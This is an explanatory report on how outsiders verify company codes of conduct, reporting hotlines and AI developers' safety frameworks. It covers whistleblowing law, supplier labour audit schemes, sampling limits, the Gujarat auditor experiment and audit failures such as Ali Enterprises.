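# Independent verification of company codes of conduct and reporting channels, and its use for AI developers

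## What is verified: codes of conduct, safety frameworks and reporting channels

Independent verification of company conduct means that someone outside a company tests whether it keeps its published promises. Most large companies publish a code of conduct, and most codes name a phone line or web page for reporting breaches. Factory auditors have long tested conduct, and researchers have more recently begun to test the reporting channels. AI developers now publish similar promises, and outsiders can adapt the same methods to test them.

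Companies can fall short of their published promises in ordinary ways. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), a field study from Harvard Business School, tested the reporting hotlines of nearly 250 large US companies and found some obstacle on at least one channel at about a fifth of them. One company's code of conduct gave a web address for its hotline, but the link led only to the company's home page. A shareholder reading the code would have concluded that the company had a hotline, but an employee with something to report would have had to search for it or give up. Such faults need not indicate bad faith, as Soltes thinks it likely that many of the faulty lines had once worked.

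### Terms

A *code of conduct* is a company's published rules for its own behaviour or that of its suppliers. A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published commitments on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, for instance by testing a new model for dangerous abilities and holding it back until certain safeguards are in place. Both began as voluntary statements, but California's SB 53 now requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026). They pose different problems for anyone checking them, because much of a typical code forbids things a bystander would recognise, such as a bribe or a falsified invoice, while much of a safety framework consists of procedures and technical judgements that few people outside the developer see.

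A *reporting channel* is any phone line, web form, address or person that a company names for reporting concerns. Companies give these channels names such as hotline, helpline or integrity line. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using the records of a single provider. A *grievance mechanism* is a reporting channel together with the process for investigating and remedying complaints, and the United Nations has published criteria for judging whether one is effective. A company can buy a phone line from a contractor in a week, but a grievance mechanism also needs investigators with the authority to question managers.

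Checks differ by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the company examines itself, usually through an internal audit or compliance department. In a second-party check, a business partner examines the company, as when a clothing brand inspects a factory against the brand's own supplier code. A third-party check is done by a *third-party assessor*, meaning a person or body outside the company that checks its claims, regardless of who pays for the work. Third-party assessors can differ in how free they are to report bad news. An audit firm that a factory hires and pays is a third party, and so is an academic who calls the factory's hotline unannounced, but the factory can decline to hire the firm again.

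### Four questions

Anyone verifying a company's promises has four things to find out:

1. Is the document adequate? A code can be too vague to break, or silent on the main risks of the business.
2. Does the company follow it? A third-party check of this is a *compliance review*.
3. Can people reach the channel? *Reachability* means that someone who follows the published instructions can deliver a report.
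4. Does a report lead to action, without retaliation? This takes in *responsiveness*, which is whether, how soon and how substantively the company answers. *Retaliation* is adverse treatment of someone because they raised a concern.

A positive answer to one of these questions is little reason to assume a positive answer to the next. For example, a company can have an adequate code and not comply with it. The two main US stock exchanges require listed companies to have a code that promotes obedience to the law, yet 27 percent of the companies in Soltes's sample had at least one publicly disclosed civil or criminal violation in the preceding three years. A reader therefore cannot infer that a company obeys the law because its code requires it to. The figure doesn't show that codes are useless, however, because there is no comparison group of similar companies without codes.

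Good conduct at a company also does not indicate whether its reporting hotline works. Different people are responsible for conduct and for the hotline, and a hotline that hardly anyone needs can fail without anyone noticing. Soltes found obstacles to reporting more often at companies whose characteristics predicted strong internal controls, possibly because fewer of their staff had reason to use the hotline.

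An unreachable or unknown channel also makes the evidence on conduct less reliable, because an absence of complaints counts in a company's favour only if staff knew of the channel and could get through. Soltes gives the example of 21st Century Fox, the US media company, which faced claims that it had ignored misconduct by one of its television hosts. The company replied that no employee had ever complained through its hotline, but people familiar with its practices recalled no discussion of a hotline. The company then said it had run one for more than a decade but had only recently begun to "highlight" it to staff.

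A working hotline also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the reports. In a trade magazine article quoted by Soltes, a forensic audit manager at ADT, a US home-security company, said that its ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the ones that contained usable information. Investigators looking into one theft of company assets found more than seven earlier hotline calls, going back two years, that could have exposed it. The manager put the loss at over $100,000 and thought that acting on the first call might have limited it to $7,000. At Wells Fargo, the US bank, officers received numerous hotline reports that staff were opening fraudulent customer accounts but did not follow up on them. A test call to either company would probably have been answered and logged without revealing that reports were being neglected.

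Reports can also have large effects. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a hotline tip at the chemicals company Chemours that led to the departure of the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and then to investigations by two federal agencies. But such a case shows only that a report led to action, not whether the person who made it faced retaliation. A company can investigate a complaint properly, dismiss the wrongdoer and still push out the person who complained. An assessor therefore has to check separately what happened to the complaint and to the complainant. Retaliation may take a year or more to become visible, for example in a missed promotion or a contract that the company does not renew.

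### Why companies have codes and hotlines

Since the early 1990s, laws and regulations have pushed companies to set up hotlines, and few have done so entirely by choice. The details of each rule explain much about what today's channels do well and badly.

In November 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidance for federal judges, introduced rules that lower a convicted organisation's fine if it had an effective compliance programme. According to Soltes, the reduction can reach 95 percent. Under the commission's current *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the programme must be "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced". Among other things, the organisation must have and publicise a system through which employees and agents can report crimes or ask for guidance without fear of retaliation. It must also evaluate the programme periodically. A single crime does not prove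 that the programme is ineffective.

Judges have almost never granted the credit. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced over thirty years, of which 11 received a reduction for an effective programme. Nearly 90 percent had no programme, and the Commission suggests that this may have contributed to their prosecution. These figures are limited evidence because they cover only sentenced organisations, 70 percent of which had fewer than 50 employees, a size at which formal programmes are presumably rare anyway. If good programmes keep companies out of court, the figures also omit the companies that benefit most. Large companies probably have a stronger incentive at the charging stage, because Department of Justice prosecutors consider the existence of a hotline, among other factors, when they decide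 whether and how to charge.

The second push came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 301, now part of *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, concerns the audit committee, the independent directors who oversee a company's accounts. The committee must set up procedures for "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints" about accounting and auditing, and for confidential, anonymous submissions by employees on the same subjects. A company that does not comply cannot keep its shares listed on a US exchange. The act does not require a telephone hotline, but setting one up was the obvious way to comply.

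Perkins Coie's *Whistleblower Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* explains that under section 301 the audit committee must handle complaints from any source, but the anonymous route is for employees. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) observed that neither the act nor the rules under it addressed what a committee must do with a complaint once it has one, which leaves the investigation largely to the company. A separate provision of the act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud or breaches of securities rules, according to guidance from OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting these therefore have a legal claim.

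The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require listed companies to have a code of conduct, and Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out their rules. A company on the New York exchange must post on its website a code for directors, officers and employees. The code should cover conflicts of interest, fair dealing, compliance with laws and several other subjects, and should encourage people to report illegal or unethical behaviour. Nasdaq prescribes fewer topics but more procedures, requiring codes to provide for prompt and consistent enforcement, protection for people who report questionable behaviour, and a fair process for deciding whether a violation has occurred. On both exchanges, only the board or one of its committees can excuse a director or executive officer from the code, and the company must disclose the waiver within four business days,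 so outsiders have something definite to check. Otherwise, the exchanges rely heavily on companies' own statements. On the New York exchange, for example, the chief executive certifies once a year that he or she knows of no violation of the listing standards, which is a first-party check.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, goes further on what happens after a report arrives. It requires member states to make private employers with 50 or more workers set up internal reporting channels. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days. It then has up to three months from the acknowledgement to tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. If it sends no acknowledgement, the three months run from the end of the seven-day period. An assessor can check whether the employer met both deadlines by comparing dates. The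 directive also requires "diligent follow-up", which can't be verified from dates alone and may properly end with the employer closing the file.

Neither the directive nor section 301 deals specifically with codes of conduct. Section 301 covers accounting and auditing. The directive, which lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection. An employee who reports that the company broke a promise no statute backs may therefore have no protection under either law. Nasdaq's requirement to protect people who report "questionable behavior" is broader, but it binds only companies listed on that exchange. The gap matters for safety frameworks to the extent that developers promise more in them than the law requires.

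### Design, operation and levels of assurance

Companies try to keep their promises through controls, which are routine steps that prevent or catch a breach, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or having two people read every hotline report. *Design effectiveness* is whether a control would meet its purpose if it worked as written. A restaurant rule that staff check the fridge temperature once a week fails on design, because meat can spoil between checks even if staff never miss one. *Operating effectiveness* is whether a control did work as written over a stated period. A rule requiring two checks a day may be well designed, but if an inspector reads three months of the temperature log and finds every Sunday blank, the rule has failed in operation.

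The link to the home page was a failure of operation, since a web address in a public code is a reasonable way to offer a hotline. A hotline that sent complaints about the chief executive to the chief executive's own office would be a failure of design, even if every call got through. An assessor can often judge design from documents in a few days. Judging operation requires records, interviews or live tests, and the findings always apply to a particular period. One successful call to a hotline in March shows that it worked that day, but is very weak evidence that it worked in January.

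Assessors also differ in how much work they do before reaching a conclusion, which accountants describe as levels of assurance. In *limited assurance*, the assessor does modest work and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem, like a mechanic who questions a used car's seller, walks round the car and takes it for a short drive. In *reasonable assurance*, the assessor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion with high, though never complete, confidence, like a mechanic who puts the car on a lift, measures the brakes and tests the engine before stating that it is in sound condition. Readers can easily read too much into a negative conclusion, because "We found no evidence that the company breached its code" may follow either a thorough search or an afternoon of interviews with managers, and they can tell which only from the description of the work.

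The statute that contains section 301 sets the higher level of assurance for financial audits, requiring procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the figures in the accounts. It sets no level of assurance for the complaints procedures it requires of the same company. Soltes points out that verifying a hotline falls outside the auditor's traditional review of internal controls, and that regulators have historically not checked hotlines either. A listed company could therefore satisfy its auditor every year even if the hotline link in its code led to the home page instead of the hotline.

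## How an assessor checks conduct against a written code

Financial auditors leave most of a code of conduct unchecked. The most widely used check is the supplier labour audit, in which a separate trade of social auditors visits factories to see how suppliers treat their workers. Typically, a small team spends a few days reading records, walking round the buildings and interviewing workers in private. It then grades its findings against a code written by a customer or an industry body.

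Three schemes show how assessors check conduct against a written code. The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an association of companies that began in electronics, has a Validated Assessment Program in which approved audit firms inspect suppliers against its code. Sedex, a membership organisation through which suppliers share data with their customers, owns an audit method called SMETA. Social Accountability International (SAI) writes SA8000, a standard that accredited firms use to certify workplaces. The RBA has published its procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

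### From clause to criterion

An auditor can't test a clause such as "treat workers fairly" until someone has written down what would count as a breach. Scheme owners do this before any visit, and an AI safety framework would need its breaches defined in the same way. Sedex's *SMETA 7.0 Annex 4 The Workplace Requirements* (2025) sets specific duties on recruitment fees. For example, an employer must pay recruitment agencies enough to cover their costs, and must find out what fees workers have paid, partly by interviewing or surveying a sample of them. An auditor can check the payments against the agencies' invoices and ask to see the survey.

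In the RBA's *Profile* of its full assessment, updated in June 2026, a policy is "adequate" if it contains every element the code requires. It is "effective" if the factory has put all those elements into practice and the result meets the requirement. Adequacy is close to design effectiveness, while effectiveness in the RBA's sense covers both operation and outcome. For example, a factory with an adequate written procedure for checking ages still fails if the auditors find a child working there.

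SA8000 has recently moved towards judging outcomes. SAI's *What has changed in the SA8000:2026 Standard?* (2026) explains that the 2014 edition barred organisations from using labour-only contracting, in which a contractor supplies workers and little else. The new edition allows any employment model that meets certain conditions, such as being transparent and supporting a decent standard of living. The change suits small organisations better but leaves more to the auditor's judgement, because auditors are more likely to disagree about whether an arrangement is transparent than about whether a contract exists. According to *Revision of SA8000*, a guide by the certification firm DNV, audits against the new edition became generally available on 1 November 2026.

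### Commissioning and scope

A customer, the RBA or the factory itself can request an RBA audit. The factory first fills in a questionnaire about its risks, and the requester names who will pay and which customers will receive alerts. According to the RBA's *VAP Audit Process*, RBA staff then invite bids from approved audit firms, choose one, and set the number of auditor-days based on the factory's size, location and workforce.

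The whole site is in scope by default, including storerooms, canteens and any dormitories that the company or its labour agent provides. This stops a factory from steering the auditors to its best workshop. A factory can ask for a narrower scope on a few grounds, such as having more than 40,000 hourly workers or having a customer who wants to keep a production area secret. The customer's head office must confirm in writing that the area is secret, and the auditors still interview people who work there. The labour requirements do not cover professional employees, whose work is mainly intellectual.

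Between three and ten days before the visit, the auditors meet the factory's managers to agree the agenda and list the documents they'll need.

### Three kinds of evidence

Auditors combine records, inspection and interviews because each has a different weakness. Records cover a long period, but the factory wrote them. An inspection lets the auditors see conditions for themselves, but only on that day. Workers know what happens on other days, though they may be afraid to talk or may have rehearsed their answers with a manager.

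The RBA requires most records to cover at least the previous 12 months, and payroll records the previous 24. If the auditors ask for additional records, the factory has 24 hours to produce them, or until noon on the last day if that is sooner. If it doesn't produce them, the auditors record a finding against it. The inspection begins with a tour of about half an hour, after which a health and safety specialist spends four to eight hours checking things like fire equipment, machine guards and chemical stores. The auditors decide where to go and how fast.

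Assessors also decide whom to interview. Sedex's *SMETA 7.0 Annex 5 Checklists* (2025) tells auditors to ask for a list of everyone scheduled to work, with details such as nationality, contract type and shift, so they can pick a representative group. In an RBA audit, no manager, colleague from the office or outside observer may sit in on the interviews. An individual interview lasts about ten minutes and a group interview about twenty. Ten minutes is not long to persuade a stranger to disclose something that could get them fired, and in a group a colleague may also repeat what they say.

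The RBA forbids retaliation and penalises auditors who reveal what a worker told them. Its *Scheme* document also requires auditors to offer workers a remote survey and a mechanism against retaliation. But the factory schedules the interviews, so managers will usually know who spoke to the auditors, even if they don't know what was said.

### A worked example: the 60-hour week

The RBA's code limits the working week to 60 hours including overtime, or to the legal maximum if that is lower, except in "emergency or unusual situations". To check compliance, an auditor has to establish which limit applies, how many hours people worked, whether the records are true and whether an exception excuses any excess.

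An assessor has to read the local law to find the limit. If the law allows 48 hours, a 55-hour week is a breach even though it is under 60. SMETA auditors, whose code is the Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI) Base Code, also apply either the law or the code, whichever protects workers more. The *ETI Base Code clause 6 interpretation* adds that a genuine collective agreement takes priority over conflicting provisions of the code, so a SMETA auditor may need to read the agreement too.

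The RBA's *RBA Validated Audit Program (VAP) Operations Manual* (2018) is out of date as a rulebook but still a good guide to the method for counting working hours. The auditor selects the records of at least the square root of the number of workers, which is 25 at a factory of 625. For each worker selected, the auditor calculates weekly hours in one busy month, one slack month and one normal month, or about 12 weeks per worker and 300 in all. Meetings, training and cleaning outside normal hours count as work.

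The auditor then compares the time cards with documents that other people made for other purposes. The manual lists many such documents, and the table shows what an auditor might learn from some of them.

| Evidence | Supports the time cards | Contradicts the time cards |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips | Pay matches the recorded hours | Pay includes overtime that the cards omit |
| Production and quality reports | No output on recorded rest days | Someone approved finished goods on a Sunday when the cards show nobody at work |
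| Accident and maintenance reports | Events fall within recorded shifts | An injury at 11 p.m., when every card ends at 8 p.m. |
| Worker interviews | Workers give the same hours and rest days | Workers say they use two time cards, or work after clocking out |
| Observation at closing time | People clock out and leave | People clock out and go back to the production line |

A single contradiction doesn't prove fraud. The date on the Sunday approval might be a mistake, so the auditor would look for other reports from that day and ask people on that line when they last worked a weekend. If workers describe Sunday shifts and the machines' maintenance log shows a repair that morning, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

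The RBA's *Criterion* on working hours, revised in September 2026, allows some long weeks caused by unforeseeable events, such as a power failure or a sudden shortage of parts. It does not allow them for holiday demand or a product launch, because the factory could have planned for those. If managers blame a run of 70-hour weeks in March on a power failure, the auditor would expect unusually short hours during the failure, a record of it made at the time and a plan for returning to normal hours. The auditor would not accept a plan written the week before the audit.

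Finally, the auditor grades the result by how far and how often people exceeded the limit. In a sample of 300 weeks, the RBA's percentages give these grades for weeks of more than 60 and up to 72 hours:

- up to 3 weeks: conformance
- 4 to 15 weeks: opportunity for improvement
- 16 to 45 weeks: minor non-conformance
- 46 to 120 weeks: major non-conformance
- more than 120 weeks: priority non-conformance, the most serious grade.

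A single week above 84 hours is also a priority finding. The grades are less severe when people work longer than the law allows but no more than 60 hours a week. A factory could break the law in this way in up to 120 of the 300 weeks and receive at most a minor finding, which counts as a pass if the factory prepares a plan to correct the problem.

The choice of months also affects how serious a finding is. Under the 2018 method, the auditor pools the busy, slack and normal months. If 12 of the 25 workers exceed 60 hours in all four weeks of the busy month and at no other time, 48 of the 300 weeks are over the limit, or 16 percent, which is a major finding. Counting only the busy month, the figure would be 48 out of 100, which would be a priority finding. Under the manual, auditors also break the results down by job and work area, but this does not undo the averaging across seasons.

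A reader who sees only the grade can't tell any of this. The Social & Labor Convergence Program (SLCP), which runs a shared factory assessment used mainly in clothing and footwear, collects the underlying figures. According to Worldly's *CAF version 1.7.1*, a guide to the assessment's data fields, the verifier enters the number of weeks sampled, the number of those weeks in which anyone worked more than 60 hours, and the percentage of sampled workers who did so in each. A customer with those numbers can apply its own threshold.

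### What a sample can miss

Suppose a factory has falsified 5 percent of its time records and an auditor draws some at random. Each draw has a 95 percent chance of producing a genuine record, so the chance that a sample of *n* records contains no false ones is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.95ⁿ. For 25 records this is 0.277, which means that the auditor misses every false record about 28 percent of the time. Bringing the chance below 5 percent takes 59 records. Rarer falsification is much harder to catch:

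| Share of records that are false | Chance that a sample of 25 contains none | Sample needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete list, that the list is long compared with the sample, and that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. The length of the list makes little difference here: with 31 false records among 625, the exact chance of missing them all is 27 percent instead of 28. An incomplete list is more serious, because the auditor cannot select a worker whom the factory has left off it.

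The least realistic assumption is that the auditor recognises every false record, since whoever falsified the time card may also have altered the payslip to match. An auditor who spots only half of the false records will miss the problem 53 percent of the time with a sample of 25, and needs to check 119 records instead of 59.

A drawback of the square-root rule is that it gives small factories small samples, even though the chance of missing a problem depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the factory. The rule doesn't require 59 records until a factory has 3,481 workers. At a factory of 100 workers with five false records, it requires a sample of ten, and the auditor would miss all five false records 58 percent of the time.

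False records may not be scattered at random. If managers keep a second set of books for the whole workforce, every record is false, and the audit depends on whether the auditor can recognise a false one. If they falsify records only for a night crew, deliberately sampling that crew works better than drawing more names from the whole factory. This supports the RBA's rule that interviewees should come from all shifts and from both permanent and temporary staff.

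Chance also affects the grades. Under the RBA's general rules, a problem that affects at least 20 percent of the sample is major, and one that affects a smaller share is minor unless it also breaks the law or is systemic. If a problem affects exactly 20 percent of a large workforce, a random sample of 25 will contain fewer than five affected workers about 42 percent of the time. In those cases, an auditor applying the percentage rule correctly would grade a major problem as minor.

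### Corrective action and the return visit

At the end of an RBA audit, the auditors explain their findings to managers, who sign an acknowledgement. The factory can comment on the draft report and appeal against findings. Reviewers who did not take part in the visit check the report before its release.

According to the *RBA 2021 Annual Report*, the RBA sometimes carries out a "Double Quality Check", in which staff obtain at least three pieces of evidence from the factory and compare them with the auditor's report. This could expose an auditor who invented or miscopied data. It is much less likely to expose false records, because the same factory supplies the evidence both times.

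The most urgent findings involve an immediate danger or a gross ethical breach. The factory must normally contain the danger at once, the RBA tells the named customers within 24 hours, and the auditors usually return within 30 days. The deadlines for excessive working hours are less clear, because different passages of the RBA's standard give 30, 90 and 180 days for correcting or rechecking a week of more than 84 hours.

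The factory sets out its remedy in a corrective action plan, which identifies the cause of each problem, the steps it will take and when it will finish them. If people work 70-hour weeks because the sales department accepts more orders than the factory can fill, the factory would have to hire more people or accept fewer orders. A better time clock would record the hours more accurately but wouldn't reduce them. According to *RBA Onsite Assessments*, the alliance's current guide to its services, factories now receive a draft plan based on the findings. The draft saves paperwork, but someone who knows the business still has to work out why the problem arose.

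Only another assessment can close a finding, even after the factory has completed the plan. For less urgent findings, the factory must wait three months after completing the plan before it can have that assessment, so that the auditors can see whether the new arrangements work over time. The RBA does not schedule these assessments itself. If neither the factory nor a customer asks for one, a major finding can remain unverified while the original report stays valid for two years.

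### Notice, payment and access to the report

Sedex's *SMETA 7.0 Annex 1 Glossary* (2025) defines three levels of notice. In an announced audit, the factory knows the date. In a semi-announced audit, it knows only the window in which the audit will take place. *Instruction on report writing* (2025), a guide for SMETA auditors, gives the example of a three-week window from 2 to 23 September 2024. In an unannounced audit, the factory gets no notice.

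An announced visit ensures that the payroll manager is there and the files are ready, but it also gives managers time to clear a blocked fire exit and coach the workers. If the assessor instead says only that the visit will fall within a three-week window, managers have to keep the exit clear for longer, which is harder, but they still have time to prepare false records because they need to do that only once. An unannounced visit is best for catching things that managers can change within hours, such as people working after they have clocked out. It is much less effective at detecting records falsified months ago, and the person who can explain the records may be away.

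The three schemes also differ in who chooses the audit firm, who pays it and who can read the result.

| | RBA full assessment | SMETA | SA8000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Normally announced | Any of the three levels | Announced or unannounced |
| Who chooses the audit firm | The RBA, after inviting bids | Usually the supplier, sometimes its customer | The workplace, from a list of accredited firms |
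| Who pays | Whoever the request names | Usually the supplier, sometimes its customer | The workplace |
| Who sees the report | The factory, named customers and linked trading partners | The supplier and customers with access through Sedex | The workplace and the certification firm |
| Result | Graded findings and a score | Findings, with no pass or fail | A certificate, if the workplace qualifies |

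The table describes ordinary audits, and each scheme has exceptions. In the RBA's recognition programme, a site with priority findings on forced or child labour may face an unannounced audit within the next 12 months. Under the SA8000 terms of the certification firm BSI (2024), a complaint or suspected bribery of an auditor leads to a special audit. SMETA auditors send sensitive findings directly to the customer, which matters if managers could trace a disclosure back to the worker who made it.

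The RBA chooses the audit firm itself, even if the factory pays, which weakens the firm's incentive to please the factory. The RBA judges firms on accuracy, professionalism and timeliness, but also on cost, which could favour quick audits. SLCP instead announced in July 2025 that factories could no longer select the same verification firm two years running, with limited exceptions. A firm that can't be rehired next year has less to gain from leniency, although it may still hope for work later.

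The public sees very little of these audits. SAI publishes a list of SA8000-certified organisations, which shows that a workplace holds a certificate but not what the auditors found there. RBA and SMETA reports go mainly to business partners. A company can publish its own results, as Intel did when it posted an RBA audit document for its assembly and test plant in Ho Chi Minh City. But companies have more reason to publish good audits than bad ones, so outsiders can't treat the published reports as typical.

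## Why audits miss violations and what makes them more accurate

A factory that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire someone else next time if it dislikes the report. It is hard to tell from the reports alone whether this makes auditors lenient, because a report with few violations may come from a well-run factory or from an auditor who ignored problems. Finding out requires inspecting the same sites again and comparing the results. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, for pollution audits rather than social audits, and also tested a remedy.

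### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system ordinarily worked. The plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the board.

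The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. If a plant broke the pollution limits, the board could close it or have its electricity cut off.

Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The low price of audits was further evidence of this. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

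The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
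- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later. This is a *back-check*, meaning a second, independent inspection of a sample of an auditor's findings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

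Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it. Pollution varies from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading will differ from one taken ten days later. But honest differences should go in both directions, and honest readings should not bunch just below the legal limit. For suspended particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, the ordinary auditors' readings did exactly that:

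| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants were over the particulate limit, while back-checks found that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, about 56 percent of back-check readings were within the limits, but auditors reported that about 85 percent were, a gap of 29 percentage points. The reform narrowed that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. It did not end false reporting, since auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the particulate limit.

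Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, but their reports depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system, and the difference falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings. The improvement was mainly in wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution.

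The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. One reason the rise was so small is that many plants started far over the limits. Biochemical oxygen demand, an indicator of organic pollution in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre in back-checks of plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. The limit was 30, so a plant at that average could halve its pollution and still break the law.

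Penalties also affected which plants cleaned up. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized if an audit was accurate. More accurate audits would presumably have changed little if the board had ignored the results.

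The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the new pay had an effect. But all those auditors moved to it at the same time, so something else that year may have contributed. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who receives a higher fee but no scrutiny can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. Without random assignment, clients would still prefer a lenient auditor, even with back-checks.

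The result may also not apply elsewhere. The experiment lasted two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. About 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that, in the ordinary system, these included the dirtiest plants. Pollution is also unusually easy to check because a second person can measure the same chimney, whereas nobody can go back and measure last month's overtime. The researchers tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant, including some of the cost of cutting pollution, and its benefits at $7,300.

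### What the records of factory audits add

Social auditors have also been studied directly, though the evidence is weaker than that on Gujarat's pollution auditors. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large, unnamed social auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

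The researchers compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, would not distort the results. They also adjusted for other factors, such as the year and the number of earlier audits. The table shows the differences that remained.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the customer | 0.6 fewer |
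| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more of the company's courses | 0.14 more |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team has both men and women, instead of only men | nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

Teams also recorded more violations if their longest-serving member had more years at the company, although each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams with more job-specific training, such as in how to detect manipulated payrolls, recorded more violations, but seven extra courses were associated with only one additional violation.

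Unlike the Gujarat figures, these have an important weakness because nobody inspected the factories a second time. The researchers know how many violations the auditors recorded but not how many there were. A team that records more may be more observant, or it may cite trivial faults that another team would ignore. The count also gives equal weight to a locked fire exit and a poorly stocked first-aid box.

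The company also did not assign the teams at random. Its managers said that they chose auditors mainly by language and availability, and that customers did not consider a factory's record when deciding who would pay. If so, the comparisons are reasonably fair, but a hidden difference could still explain effects this small.

The effect of who pays seems small compared with the false readings in Gujarat, perhaps partly because all the audits came from one auditing company. If a factory switched to a more lenient company, its later audits would not be in the data, so the harm from factories shopping around for lenient auditors can't be measured from this study. The customer also nearly always chose which factories to audit, even when the factory paid.

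Repeated audits recorded steadily fewer violations. A factory's second audit found 0.9 fewer than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer. The decline could mean that factories correct their faults, but it could also mean that managers learn what auditors check.

A Cornell University team found that about 45 percent of 40,458 audits, conducted in 13 countries over seven years, relied on falsified or otherwise unreliable information (Judd and Kuruvilla, 2020, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, The Conversation). More than half of the 31,652 audits in China and India were unreliable, so the share in the other 11 countries was at most about 27 percent.

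The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. This is consistent with managers altering records to hide long hours and low pay. In one case, an audit firm examined the same supplier twice in the same period and reached very different judgements.

The 45 percent can include audits in which the auditor noticed that the time cards were false, so it is not the share of audits that missed a violation. "Unreliable" also covers more than deliberate forgery. The researchers got their data from companies and other groups that agreed to share it under nondisclosure agreements, so the audits are not a random sample from the world's factories, and outsiders would find it hard to recheck the work. The figure is still high enough that a customer shouldn't trust an audit's figures on hours and pay without knowing how the auditor tested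 them.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. RINA Services, an accredited Italian certification company, had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard that covers safety as well as matters such as child labour and working hours. The factory had received the certificate only three weeks before the fire, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. Some of the workers were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which Short and colleagues describe as clear violations of the standard.

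In September 2018, an association of survivors and victims' families, together with unions and campaign groups, complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point. This government office handles complaints against companies under guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to OECD Watch, which tracks such cases, the groups alleged that RINA should have found child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems at the factory. According to the OECD's record, RINA replied that it had followed the accreditation rules and denied breaching the guidelines.

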